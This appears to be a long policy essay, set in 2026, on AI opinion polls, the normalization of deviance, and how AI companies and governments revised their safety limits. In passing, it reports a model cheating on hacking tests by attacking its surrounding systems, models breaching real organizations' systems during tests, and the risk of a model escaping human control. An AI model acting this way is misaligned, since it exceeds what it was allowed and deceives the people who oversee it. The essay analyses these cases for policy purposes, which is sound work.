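Other answers followed a similar path. The share who expected AI to reduce US jobs over the next decade dipped from 75 to 73 percent in 2025, then rose to 79. The share with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly rose for two years to 31 percent, then fell to 27, which is still higher than in 2023 or 2024. Adults under 30 again changed most. In one year, the share of them who thought AI did more harm than good rose from 36 to 47 percent, and the share with no trust at all in businesses' use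 of it rose from 29 to 41.

Quinnipiac University found a similar shift. In March 2026, 55 percent of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, up 11 points from a year earlier, according to Bloomberg Law's *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them* (2026). By September the figure was 53 percent.

Pew's total rose only two points between 2025 and 2026, but this is compatible with the other polls. Someone who was already more concerned than excited in 2025 could have thought then that AI did equal harm and good, and decided a year later that it did more harm. Gallup's poll would record that change, but Pew's would not.

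Gallup also asked people to compare AI with humans at particular tasks. Between 2023 and 2026, the share who said AI was worse fell by seven points for driving, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Most of those who changed their minds now thought AI was about as good as a person, and few thought it was better. People had noticed some improvement, but the share who thought AI did more harm than good was about the same as in 2023. Either better performance does not in itself worry people much, or something else offset the worry.

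### Belief in catastrophe fell and then recovered

Four parts of public opinion about AI have moved differently, though people often treat them as one: general concern, belief that AI could cause a catastrophe, the issue's salience, and support for a ban or pause. A limit on superintelligence may depend more on the last three than on general concern.

YouGov has repeatedly asked Americans how concerned they are that AI will end the human race. It asked a very large sample in April 2023 (YouGov, 2023) and repeated the question that November (YouGov, 2023). MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI* reports a survey from late 2024, and YouGov published two more results in 2025.

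| Date | Very or somewhat concerned | Adults surveyed |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | 20,810 |
| November 2023 | 43% | 1,989 |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | 1,110 |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | 1,112 |

The ten-point fall up to late 2024 is what habituation predicts, and it happened while general concern in Pew's surveys stayed level. People apparently became less afraid of extinction without feeling better about AI in their lives. The six-point recovery is less certain. The June 2025 survey had a margin of error of about four points, and if March's was similar, chance could account for a difference of up to nearly six points.

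Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that a year later, in September, 73 percent of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, 30 points above YouGov's last result. Widely publicized warnings about rogue AI agents preceded the poll and may have raised the figure. The wording probably raised it too, because it is easier to be concerned that AI "could potentially threaten" survival than that it will end the human race. The 30-point difference therefore overstates how much opinion changed.

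Both questions also leave "concerned" undefined. A person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still call it concerning because it would be so terrible. The Argument, a US magazine, asked 3,008 registered voters how likely human extinction from AI was, and 27 percent called it likely (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

In Britain, too, YouGov (2023) found that the share of people who named AI among the top threats to humanity's survival had jumped ten points, after six years of tracking. This makes it less likely that the American jump came only from domestic politics, but a survey from 2023 cannot show whether the alarm lasted.

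### Few people put AI first

Few Americans name AI as the country's most important problem, however frightening people say it is. Gallup's *Most Important Problem* records what Americans answer each month when asked to name that problem without a list to choose from. Its closest category to AI is "advancement of computers/technology". Together with a topline published by Gallup (2026), it shows that no more than 1 percent gave such an answer in any month from January to September 2026. Gallup may have counted some worries about AI under unemployment, but that category never passed 3 percent. In September, 30 percent named the government or poor leadership and 13 percent named the cost of living.

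Questions that remind people of AI produce higher figures. In Jain's poll, 6 percent put AI among their top two issues. *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that 35 percent called AI one of the most important issues for their vote in an October 2026 survey by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research center at the University of Chicago. The economy, at 85 percent, and health care, at 69 percent, ranked far higher. The rise from 1 to 6 to 35 percent comes largely from differences in the questions and does not show that salience grew during the year.

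Jain's poll also shows that fear of AI is only weakly connected to the priority voters give it. Twenty-seven percent of voters thought extinction from AI was likely, but 25 percent thought so and left AI out of their top two issues. About 2 percent, or roughly one in fourteen of those who expected extinction, also put AI in their top two. This group made up only about a third of the voters who gave AI high priority, so the rest had other reasons.

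Voters can quickly come to care more about an issue. Jain compares AI with abortion. Polls before 2022 showed that ending the constitutional right to abortion would be unpopular, but not how badly it would hurt Republicans once the Supreme Court did it. Kobe Yank-Jacobs, discussing the AI results with Jain, worried that it would take a crisis to make voters care about AI. For now, a politician who ignored AI would lose few votes over it, even though most voters are concerned.

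### Support for a ban depends on the alternatives

The best evidence that support for bans has changed comes from the Sentience Institute's Artificial Intelligence, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asks a representative sample of US adults the same questions in different years. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that support for banning technologies related to AI sentience, the capacity to have feelings or experiences, rose between 2021 and 2023. *Public opinion on AI safety* reports that people also came to expect more harm from AI over those two years.

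*AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that support for a global ban on developing sentient AI had risen to 70 percent by 2023. This shows that large majorities will tell a pollster they favor a permanent ban on a technology. But a machine might be superintelligent without having feelings, so a person could support a ban on sentient AI and oppose one on superintelligent AI. The increase in support also ended just as the period of rapid AI releases began.

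AIMS also found that 49 percent of adults in 2023 thought AI was developing too fast. In February 2026, 63 percent of the 5,119 adults in Gottfried and colleagues' Pew survey said AI was advancing too quickly. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports almost the same result from an AP-NORC poll in October. The pollsters used different wording, so the 14-point rise since 2023 is only suggestive. Still, similar shares were unsure in AIMS (19 percent) and Pew (16 percent). The difference is mostly in the share who thought the pace was about right, which was 30 percent in 2023 and 19 percent in 2026.

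Polls about superintelligence and pauses are mostly from 2025 and 2026 and have not repeated the same question long enough to show a trend. Some found large majorities in favor of stopping. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for limits on advanced AI, found that just under two-thirds of US adults favored an immediate pause until developers prove it safe, though people tended to see its development as inevitable. In September 2026, Common Dreams reported that a poll by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, found 68 percent support for the Sanders–Casar proposal among more than 1,300 likely voters. Because that proposal combines a temporary pause with a permanent ban, the result does not show how many people wanted both.

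Support for stopping AI development is much lower when people can choose something milder. When Quinnipiac offered four options in September 2026, 30 percent of respondents wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, while 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. In June, the AI Policy Institute's *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that likely voters preferred required safeguards to either an outright ban or no regulation. The institute favors stronger AI regulation, but Quinnipiac, a university pollster, found a similar preference.

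Many voters will therefore accept a ban that isn't their first choice. A conditional ban may suit them better. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that in the same June survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build smarter-than-human AI until they could show that people could control it. If a company produced convincing evidence of control, someone who agrees with that would have reason to drop their opposition, but a permanent ban would stay in place regardless.

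People may also doubt that officials could make a limit work. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 percent of Americans had little or no confidence that the US government would regulate AI effectively, up from 62 percent in 2024. Some may want a simple ban because they do not trust regulators to judge which systems are safe, while others may see no point in a law they expect the government to enforce badly.

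### Worry about jobs is different from worry about superintelligence

Job loss is one of the most common and fastest-growing worries about AI. In Pew's surveys, the share of respondents who expected AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 64 percent in 2024 to 71 percent in 2026. Quinnipiac University (2026) found a rise from 56 to 70 percent between April 2025 and March 2026.

Worry about losing work to AI gives only partial support to a ban on superintelligence. The ban would not stop a company from replacing clerks or programmers with AI far below that level. A worried clerk might still support the ban, because a machine better than people at nearly everything could leave no job to move to. But that clerk might prefer retraining, a jobs guarantee or a limit on office automation. Jain's poll, however, found that voters opposed banning automation in most industries. The exceptions were software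 engineering and manufacturing, the two most exposed to AI.

However, people's fears for their own industries cannot explain why Americans became more pessimistic about AI's effect on society. In YouGov's surveys, the share of workers who expected AI to reduce jobs in their own industry fell from 48 percent in August 2024 to 31 percent in June 2025, while the share of Americans who expected AI to affect society negatively rose from 34 percent in December 2024 to 47 percent in June 2025. That June, 63 percent were very concerned about misleading video and audio deepfakes, 50 percent about dependence on technology, and 16 percent about the end of the human race.

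People also worry more about human misuse of AI than about AI acting alone. When Quinnipiac asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents. Even so, CBS found that most Americans worry at least somewhat about AI models acting on their own to harm people. A ban on superintelligence would mainly address that danger, although it would also keep the most powerful possible tool away from criminals and hostile governments. Its supporters face a difficulty because many worried people have a more immediate problem in mind.

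### The same answer may mean something different

Pew asks about the "increased use" of AI, so the baseline for its question shifts as AI use grows. In 2021, someone who was more concerned than excited may have objected to AI writing school essays. In 2026, the same person may accept the essays but object to AI agents running a company's accounts. They give the same answer in both years, even though they now accept much more AI use. A question about whether AI is developing too fast has the same problem, because people can accept everything that exists and still object to the next step.

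The word "AI" also means something different now. Many people who answered in 2021 were probably thinking of voice assistants, recommended videos or robots in films, since ChatGPT did not exist yet. If people in 2026 had the same technology in mind, they might be far less concerned than people were in 2021. Level concern is therefore consistent with either little normalization or a lot of normalization offset by concern about new abilities.

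Pollsters could separate these possibilities by asking half of their respondents about increased use of AI and the other half about its current use. If people were getting used to each level of AI but still feared the next, concern about current use would fall over the years while concern about increased use stayed high. Pollsters could also describe the same AI system every year, such as an agent that can do a day's office work without supervision, and ask whether companies should be allowed to sell it.

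National totals also hide changes that cancel out. If a tenth of Americans stopped worrying in a given year and another tenth began, the total would stay the same. Pew draws its respondents from a standing panel, so it could look for such changes among people who answered more than once. Most surveys of opinion on AI capture only one moment, according to Our World in Data, which names two repeated YouGov surveys among the few exceptions. One covers workers' worries about automation of their jobs, and the other covers whether people think robots will ever surpass human intelligence.

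## Do AI companies and regulators move their own limits as models improve?

Engineers, managers and regulators could relax their standards as models improve, even while most voters stay worried. The best-known account of how this happens is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), a study of the US space shuttle that broke apart in January 1986. Vaughan called the process the normalization of deviance, in which an organization gradually accepts departures from its own safety standards because no disaster has followed.

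### How NASA got used to damaged seals

Rubber seals called O-rings kept hot gas from escaping through the joints between segments of the space shuttle's booster rockets. Engineers who inspected the rings after some flights found that the gas had eroded them, which was not supposed to happen. They recorded the damage openly. But every shuttle came home, and each safe return became evidence that some erosion was acceptable, so the next damaged ring seemed normal.

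On the night before Challenger's last launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's boosters, warned that the O-rings could fail in the freezing weather forecast for the morning. The launch had already been delayed several times. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) describes how the pressure from these delays had reversed the burden of proof. Engineers had once needed to show that a flight was safe, but now anyone who wanted to stop it had to show that it was unsafe. Managers overruled the warning, and the shuttle broke apart 73 seconds after liftoff, killing all seven astronauts.

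All 24 shuttle flights before Challenger's last launch had returned safely, but this was weaker evidence of safety than it seemed. Even if each flight had a 1-in-25 chance of disaster, 24 in a row would return safely about 38 percent of the time (0.96²⁴ ≈ 0.38). The earlier flights were also a poor guide to this one because none had launched in such cold weather.

In Vaughan's account, the people who approved the launch were experienced and sincerely thought it was safe. A manager who knows a launch is dangerous but goes ahead to keep to the schedule has made a bad decision, but has not normalized the risk. This distinction matters for AI because a company that loosens a safety rule to keep up with a competitor may know that it is taking more risk.

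### How far the comparison with AI companies goes

Barkett and colleagues think that four mechanisms behind past disasters are now at work in AI companies. The first is production pressure. Companies compete to release models, and governments compete with one another, so staff have reasons to treat safety testing as a delay. The second is false assurance from past success, similar to what happened with the O-rings. When a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, managers may conclude that both the model and the tests were sound, and ask for less evidence about the next model.

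The third mechanism, structural secrecy, can occur without anyone hiding anything, because the people who find a problem in a large organization often work far from those who could act on it. Before the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators had learned to deal with minor faults informally, without reporting or analyzing each one. When a valve stuck open, they could not tell from the confusing instrument readings what was happening in the reactor. At an AI company, safety researchers might document a danger in a report that never affects the decision to release a model.

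The last mechanism is the erosion of independent oversight. Boeing employees did much of the safety certification for the 737 MAX on behalf of the US aviation regulator, and two of the planes crashed, one in 2018 and one in 2019. AI companies have even more control over their oversight, since they mostly write their own safety policies, run the tests and decide whether they have passed. Outsiders also struggle to check the results, because much of the necessary expertise comes from building the models.

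Most of this case is analogy, as Barkett and colleagues admit. They write that "consistency is not proof", and that the same evidence also fits companies learning under difficult conditions. They chose disasters that investigators had documented unusually well, so their examples show how the mechanisms work but not how often organizations under the same pressures avoid disaster. They also cite a review of 33 studies that found these dynamics in all five industries it covered, from aviation to healthcare. If the dynamics are that common, finding them in AI companies is not a strong reason to expect a catastrophe.

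There is little direct evidence about AI companies. The paper cites four works to support its claim that people who urge caution now bear the burden of proof, but three were published between 2014 and 2018, before ChatGPT. The works can explain why companies might behave this way, but not whether they do so now. Public statements by former OpenAI employees such as Daniel Kokotajlo, Jan Leike and William Saunders are more direct evidence, and several of the accounts Barkett and colleagues cite describe standards slipping as successive releases went well. But people who resign over safety are probably more critical than colleagues who stay.

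AI also differs from the earlier cases. An engineer can measure how far an O-ring has eroded, but it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning sign at all. But AI companies employ large safety teams and discuss these risks much more openly than NASA or Boeing did. Barkett and colleagues argue that awareness is not enough if the pressures stay the same, though they concede that this is easier to assert than to verify.

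Normalization of deviance also requires a standard to deviate from. NASA had a design specification, but the AI industry has no mature safety standard, so common practice can become the standard by default. The best substitute is the set of limits that companies put in writing before their models became dangerous.

### Do inspectors miss misconduct that grows slowly?

Experiments by Gino and Bazerman (2009), reported in *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, seemed to show that individuals, as well as organizations, accept bad behavior more easily when it develops gradually. Participants looked at pictures of a jar of pennies and approved or rejected someone else's estimate of the money inside. To approve an estimate, they had to sign a statement that they honestly believed it was within 10 percent of the true amount.

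The jar always held about $10. One group saw estimates that stayed near $10 for ten rounds and then jumped to $14, while the other saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round until they reached $14 in round 11. Both groups saw the same inflated estimates from then on. Participants earned 4 percent of any estimate they approved, but there was a 10 percent chance of a check, with a $5 fine if the estimate was too far off. Approving a $14 estimate therefore earned them only about 6 cents on average.

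| Experiment | Participants | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a sudden jump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, rounds 11–16 | 76 | 52% | 24% |
| Study 2, rounds 11–12 | 74 | 43% | 12% |

In the second study, participants also made their own estimates and earned money for accuracy. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, compared with $10.23 in the other group, suggesting that the slow inflation had changed what some people believed, though not enough to make them believe in $14. The sudden jump did not keep approval low for long, either. In the first study, approval in that group rose from 3 percent in round 11 to 37 percent in round 16.

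These results should no longer carry much weight. In February 2025, Max Bazerman wrote on Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors report the source of the data in their joint papers, that he no longer stands by the paper's claims. He had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study from the paper, and it did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data.

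Studies of people's own misconduct conflict on whether gradual steps make serious offenses more likely. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes four experiments by David Welsh and colleagues that support the idea that small offenses lead to larger ones. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four other experiments in which people were more likely to commit a severely corrupt act when the chance came abruptly than when they had first committed minor ones. Neither set of experiments tested inspectors who judge other people's work. The colored-dot experiment by Levari and colleagues found no clear difference between gradual and sudden change.

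There is no good experimental evidence that a person who approves AI models will let more through because each is only slightly more capable than the last. Vaughan's theory could still hold, because it does not rely only on what one person notices. NASA's engineers noticed the erosion and wrote it down, but each written acceptance became a precedent for the next. The most useful evidence of whether AI companies do the same is what they wrote and what they later did.

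### What happened when models reached the limits

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a similar Preparedness Framework that December, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely*. Both policies define levels of dangerous capability and list the precautions the company must take at each. The table compares what happened when models reached three of these levels and when two governments faced decisions about their own limits.

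| Limit | Original requirement | When it came into play | What happened | Had the text changed first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's AI Safety Level 3 | Strong protection against theft; no release if expert testers find a meaningful risk of catastrophic misuse | May 2025, Claude Opus 4 | Release with Level 3 protections | Yes, most recently about a week before |
| OpenAI's "High" level for hacking | Cut remaining risk to "medium" before release | February 2026 | Release with added safeguards | Yes, in April 2025 |
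| OpenAI's "Critical" level for hacking | Cut remaining risk to "high" before further development and to "medium" before release | August 2026, GPT-6 Astra | Partial pauses, then release in September | Yes, in April 2025, with another revision planned |
| US control over model releases | No published threshold | June 2026, Anthropic's two most advanced models | Forced withdrawal, then return after 19 days | There was no threshold to change |
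| EU duties for high-risk AI | Compliance from August 2026 or August 2027 | July 2026 | Postponement to December 2027 and August 2028 | Yes, six days before the first deadline |

In four of the five cases, the text changed before the limit took effect. This alone does not show whether the changes were reasonable, or even whether they weakened the limits.

Anthropic added the Level 3 protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached the threshold. About a week earlier, it had narrowed the security requirement to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders. Stopping such insiders may have been unrealistic, but narrowing a requirement just before having to meet it gives outsiders a reason to be suspicious.

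Anthropic made a larger change in February 2026, when it dropped its promise to unilaterally halt training if its safeguards fell short. It argued that the world could end up less safe if one developer paused while others pressed ahead. This clearly loosened a limit, but the reason was competition. Anthropic was still warning that AI could be catastrophic, so the change is poor evidence that it had come to see the danger as ordinary.

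### OpenAI changed its limits in both directions

OpenAI's original *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) allowed the company to release a model only if it assessed the risk remaining after safeguards as "medium" or lower, and to continue developing one only if that risk was "high" or lower. A model with dangerous abilities could therefore still reach the public if safeguards reduced the risk enough.

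The April 2025 revision replaced this rule with a less precise one. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company can release a model with High or Critical capabilities once its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. OpenAI said it had streamlined the levels into two clear thresholds, removing "low" and "medium" because they had played no operational role. That is hard to reconcile with the old release rule, which depended on the "medium" level. Outsiders could at least compare a model with the old definition of medium risk, but now OpenAI's leadership decides what counts as "sufficiently" minimized.

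The 2025 revision made the Critical level easier to reach for hacking and harder to reach for biological weapons. In 2023, a model could reach the Critical level for hacking by finding and exploiting unknown security flaws "across all software projects" without human help. The 2025 version requires this only for many well-protected, critical systems, so a model can reach the level sooner. A model that enabled anyone to create a known biological threat would have been Critical in 2023, but in the 2025 version, helping people with basic technical training to create one counts only as High.

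OpenAI also tied some baselines to fixed dates. To decide whether a model helps novices make biological weapons, the company compares it with the tools available in 2021. It measures the acceleration of AI research against the pace in 2024. Without those dates, testers might compare each new model with the previous year's and find that it added little danger.

But another clause lets the baseline move. If a competitor releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own, because the danger already exists. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase overall risk, announce the change, and keep its safeguards stronger than the competitor's. Fortune (2025) reported that the revision split safety experts, several of whom praised OpenAI for publishing it. The conditions make a race to the bottom less likely, but companies could still loosen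 their safeguards in turn, each staying slightly stricter than the one before.

### How OpenAI handled its first Critical model

An outside commentator wrote in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the 2025 threshold for Critical hacking abilities sounded "extremely high". Less than a year and a half later, on August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such abilities in Astra, an unreleased model (*Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities*, 2026). It paused work with Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and extended its monitoring to every use of the model as an agent.

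The 2025 framework called for OpenAI to "halt further development" if a model reached the Critical level, until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard. OpenAI paused only part of its work. It had already paused some training for two weeks, mainly because of the Hugging Face incident, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that its largest planned training run was still on hold on August 18. Many other tasks involving Astra also remained paused, but some training and testing continued where the new controls were in place.

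OpenAI could argue that it complied, since on August 7 it only suspected that Astra was Critical. It confirmed the rating on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). By then it had developed the safeguards and, on August 28, restarted the large run. The framework let OpenAI judge both when a model had reached the threshold and when the standard for safeguards was good enough. The 2023 version described a hypothetical model on course to become Critical at hacking. In that example, development stopped until safeguards were ready, and an independent audit confirmed them before the model crossed the threshold.

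OpenAI released the model as GPT-6 Astra on September 3, two days after confirming the rating, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). It initially limited access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. Astra refused 91.5 percent of test requests designed to trick it into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI had other defenses against the requests that Astra didn't refuse. In another test, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks and a chance to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. Without production safeguards, Sol tried to cheat this way 56 percent of the time, and Astra never did.

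OpenAI gave Astra its most serious rating. A company that had become used to dangerous models could have explained away the test results and rated Astra only High, so this record does not fit a simple story of drift. Later evidence supports that rating, and the same one for GPT-6.2 Astra. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. Both models took over a well-protected simulated company network in every completed run, but the testers had switched off the safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access.

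The practical meaning of the "Critical" rating weakened. It sounds like a reason to stop, but the public could use Astra less than four weeks after OpenAI first suspected that the model was Critical. This does not prove that OpenAI lowered its standards, since its 2023 policy also allowed the release of a Critical model with strong enough safeguards. But that policy required OpenAI to show that the remaining risk was no more than medium. OpenAI no longer scores the remaining risk, so outsiders cannot tell whether Astra would have met that requirement.

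The framework could make drift more likely with later models. OpenAI wrote in 2025 that it could often reuse safeguards, and that most releases might need few new ones and little further testing. This saves effort when two models are similar, but NASA also relied on earlier flights that seemed similar, and the difference in temperature mattered. Barkett and colleagues recommend treating an earlier release as "precedent rather than proof" and requiring fresh evidence for every more capable generation. GPT-6.2 Astra was the first test of whether a second Critical model would get as much scrutiny as the first.

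In 2025, OpenAI said it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical. In May 2026, it still described the framework as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks (OpenAI, 2026). Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company was rewriting it, now that models were approaching or reaching thresholds mostly set in 2023. OpenAI judged Astra by the 2025 definition, so it did not move that threshold to keep the model below it. The next version will show whether the experience led OpenAI to make its limits stricter or looser.

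### Governments tightened one limit and delayed another

In June 2026, an executive order called for a voluntary system in which the US government could examine leading AI models for up to 30 days before release. The order said it did not create a licensing requirement. But on June 12, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which did not return until July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that the result amounts to licensing in practice.

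The government was therefore willing to intervene more forcefully in 2026 than its own policy suggested. The models' return after nineteen days is weak evidence that officials had got used to them, because that is very little time for anyone's sense of danger to reset. Negotiation or new assurances from Anthropic could explain the decision better. Without a published threshold, however, outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials are applying the same standard to each model. In early November, the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework, according to The Information. Standards could therefore drift without outsiders noticing.

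The European Union postponed a limit it had already published. Its AI Act imposes duties on companies that supply or use high-risk AI, for example in hiring or education. The first of these duties were due to apply from August 2, 2026. An amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them by 16 months, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). It also delayed the remaining duties, which cover AI built into regulated products, by a year.

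The European Commission, which had proposed the delay in 2025, said the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. Large European companies had also lobbied for a postponement. Both could have contributed to the delay, and neither implies that officials had become less worried about AI. The same amendment banned apps that create fake nude images of people, which suggests lawmakers were still willing to add restrictions. The high-risk duties concern how organizations use AI, not how capable the most advanced models may become, so the delay is only indirect evidence about what would happen to a ban on superintelligence.

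Rivalry between countries may also explain why limits loosen. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), the law professor Gilad Abiri argues that many governments believe they must give up safety rules to win an AI race. He cites US Vice President JD Vance's warning at a 2025 summit in Paris that excessive regulation could kill the industry, and companies that invoke competition with China. Abiri thinks the policy is self-defeating, partly because a lead does not last. By his account, the performance gap between US and Chinese systems shrank from 9 to 2 percent in 13 months.

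Some officials want fewer rules because they expect AI to determine which countries become powerful, as Trump argued at the United Nations. Reminding them how far AI has come since 2023 would not restore a limit and could strengthen their argument for removing it. An agreement that bound rival countries would address their concern.

### Did later incidents get a weaker response?

During 2026, models from several leading companies entered real organizations' computer systems during tests. If companies and regulators were getting used to such incidents, they should have responded most strongly to the first and less strongly to later ones of similar seriousness. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face breach included pausing some training for two weeks and adding monitoring, which it estimated would use about 20 percent as much computing power as the work being monitored. That is a substantial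 response and a useful baseline for judging later ones.

The incidents of 2026 are a poor test of habituation, though. Companies disclosed most of them within a span of about two months, and the models did more damage in some than in others. Disclosures also encouraged other companies to look for similar cases. Axios reported that Anthropic found breaches by its own models after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident. A company that learns about an old breach this way may already have fixed the weakness, so a mild response would not necessarily mean it cared less. A fair test would compare similar breaches a year or more apart, recording how long each company stopped work and which rules it changed.

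### Telling learning from drift

Companies accused of repeatedly moving their own limits can fairly reply that they wrote the first thresholds before anyone had seen a model that could cross them. OpenAI called its 2023 levels "speculative" and said it would refine them as research improved. Keeping a bad threshold just because it is old would be foolish. The original condition about exploiting flaws in all software was a bad threshold because a model could be extremely dangerous long before it could do that.

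But the same argument can justify almost any change. A company nearing a threshold knows more than it did when it set the threshold, but it also has more to lose by keeping it. Barkett and colleagues suggest looking at many revisions together. If companies are learning, changes should follow new information about safety and make thresholds clearer or stronger, whereas if they are drifting, changes should follow competitors' releases and make the rules more permissive.

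It will often be hard to tell from a revision's timing what prompted it. The lead on the Epoch Capabilities Index has typically changed hands about every seven weeks. If it changed exactly that often, 57 percent of randomly chosen dates would fall within four weeks after a change, so many revisions would come soon after a rival's success by chance alone. New safety results also appear constantly. OpenAI's April 2025 revision came three months after DeepSeek's R1 had shaken American AI companies, but OpenAI also said its models were about to acquire dangerous abilities, and either could explain the revision.

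Even a reliable link to competitors' releases would not show normalization in Vaughan's sense, because managers could have known they were accepting more danger and thought competition left them no choice. In that case they need a rule that also binds their rivals, whereas managers who have stopped seeing a danger may need outside reviewers who are not used to it.

It would be better evidence of habituation if people no longer recognized a change as a departure from the standard. NASA's managers came to regard O-ring erosion as part of normal operation, so they no longer thought they were making an exception. There could be similar evidence in an AI company's internal records if staff once treated a behavior as a reason to stop a release, then later listed it as a known issue without new evidence that it was harmless. A company that announces an exception, explains it and sets an end date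 still recognizes the standard, though the exception may be unwise.

Outside reviewers could test for habituation. A company could give its safety results for a new model to two groups of experts, one that had worked on earlier models and one that had not, and ask both whether to approve it. If the experienced group approved more often, it might have become too comfortable with the risks, or it might understand the evidence better. To tell which, the company could add a few past cases in which a danger later turned out to be real. If the experienced group missed more of these dangers than the other group, it would probably have become too comfortable.

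Companies could also apply the old rules alongside the new ones. Whenever OpenAI changes its framework, it could publish how its latest model would have fared under the previous version, so that readers could judge the change for themselves. For Astra, this would have shown that the 2025 definition of Critical was stricter in one respect than the 2023 definition, and it would have required OpenAI to say whether the remaining risk was medium.

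It also matters who can approve a revision. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a team of senior staff, recommends changes, but the company's leadership makes the final decision. Under the 2023 framework, leadership could act without the group, though the board could reverse the decision. If the same executives are responsible for releasing a model and for deciding what counts as safe enough, their revisions will be hard to distinguish from drift, even when they only correct honest mistakes.

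## Does gradual progress weaken the political will to ban superintelligence, or build it?

A company's leaders can change its safety policy whenever they agree to, but a legal ban on superintelligence needs a majority to pass it and later officials who will enforce it even when that is expensive or unpopular. Gradual progress could make both groups less willing to act, for four reasons: no single improvement seems worth a fight, no event makes it respectable to be alarmed, a growing industry has more to lose from a ban, and people stop listening to warnings after earlier false alarms.

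### No single improvement seems worth a fight

Philosophers have an old puzzle about small steps, the sorites or heap paradox. A million grains of sand make a heap, and "heap" has no sharp boundary, so removing one grain never seems to turn a heap into something else. As Mahtani (2018), in *Vagueness*, points out, it seems to follow that a single grain is a heap, which is absurd. The same reasoning works for AI:

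1. GPT-4 was not superintelligent.
2. If a model is not superintelligent, then a model that is one index point better isn't either.
3. So no model is ever superintelligent, however many points it gains.

Philosophers disagree about what has gone wrong. In a degree theory of truth, the second claim is almost true at every step, and the small errors add up. If "this model is superintelligent" became half a percentage point truer with each release, nobody would notice the difference between neighboring models, yet the statement would go from entirely false to entirely true over 200 releases. In the epistemic theory, a sharp boundary exists but nobody can know where it is. This theory may fit danger better than it fits heaps, since there could be a first model able to escape human control permanently. People might let that model through because it looked so much like the one before.

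The paradox doesn't make limits impossible. Speed limits work even though a driver at 66 miles an hour is hardly more dangerous than one at 65. But the paradox does make a limit's exact position hard to defend, because a company can always ask why the law forbids its new model and allows one that is almost as good.

The law professor Eugene Volokh gave reasons why voters might not object to small steps either. *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (Volokh, 2003) sets out several ways in which one legal change can lead to another, including "small change tolerance". The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes (Reposted)* illustrates this with a ban on .50-caliber rifles, which few people own. Most voters would not care much, since they have limited time for politics and prefer to spend it on big changes. They might accept the view of institutions they usually trust. Reporters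 also lose interest, and a journalist who pitches a story about the sixth or seventh step in a series is unlikely to succeed.

People who object to a small step can look like fanatics. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Desire to Avoid Seeming Extremist* suggests that voters and legislators who want to seem moderate may keep quiet for this reason. Legislators may also concede a small matter in exchange for something they want more.

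Volokh was writing about laws, each of which needs a vote. A new AI model usually doesn't need one, so it can be released while few people are paying attention, but a ban requires many busy people to pay attention at once. He also notes that a committed minority can beat a majority that cares less. AI companies care a great deal about AI policy, while hardly any voters name AI as the country's most important problem.

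But Volokh called the effect plausible and "far from a certain one", and gave a counterexample. If some voters oppose any tax increase at all, a government may find it easier to raise a rate from 20 to 40 percent in one big fight than to win ten fights over two points each. Frequent AI releases could likewise give opponents many chances to recruit. Supporters of limits on AI can also take small steps. Volokh cites a mayor of Stockton, California, who saw a ban on assault weapons as the first of many gun laws. Legislators could start by requiring incident reports for AI, then add audits and licenses, and finally pass a ban.

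### No event makes alarm respectable

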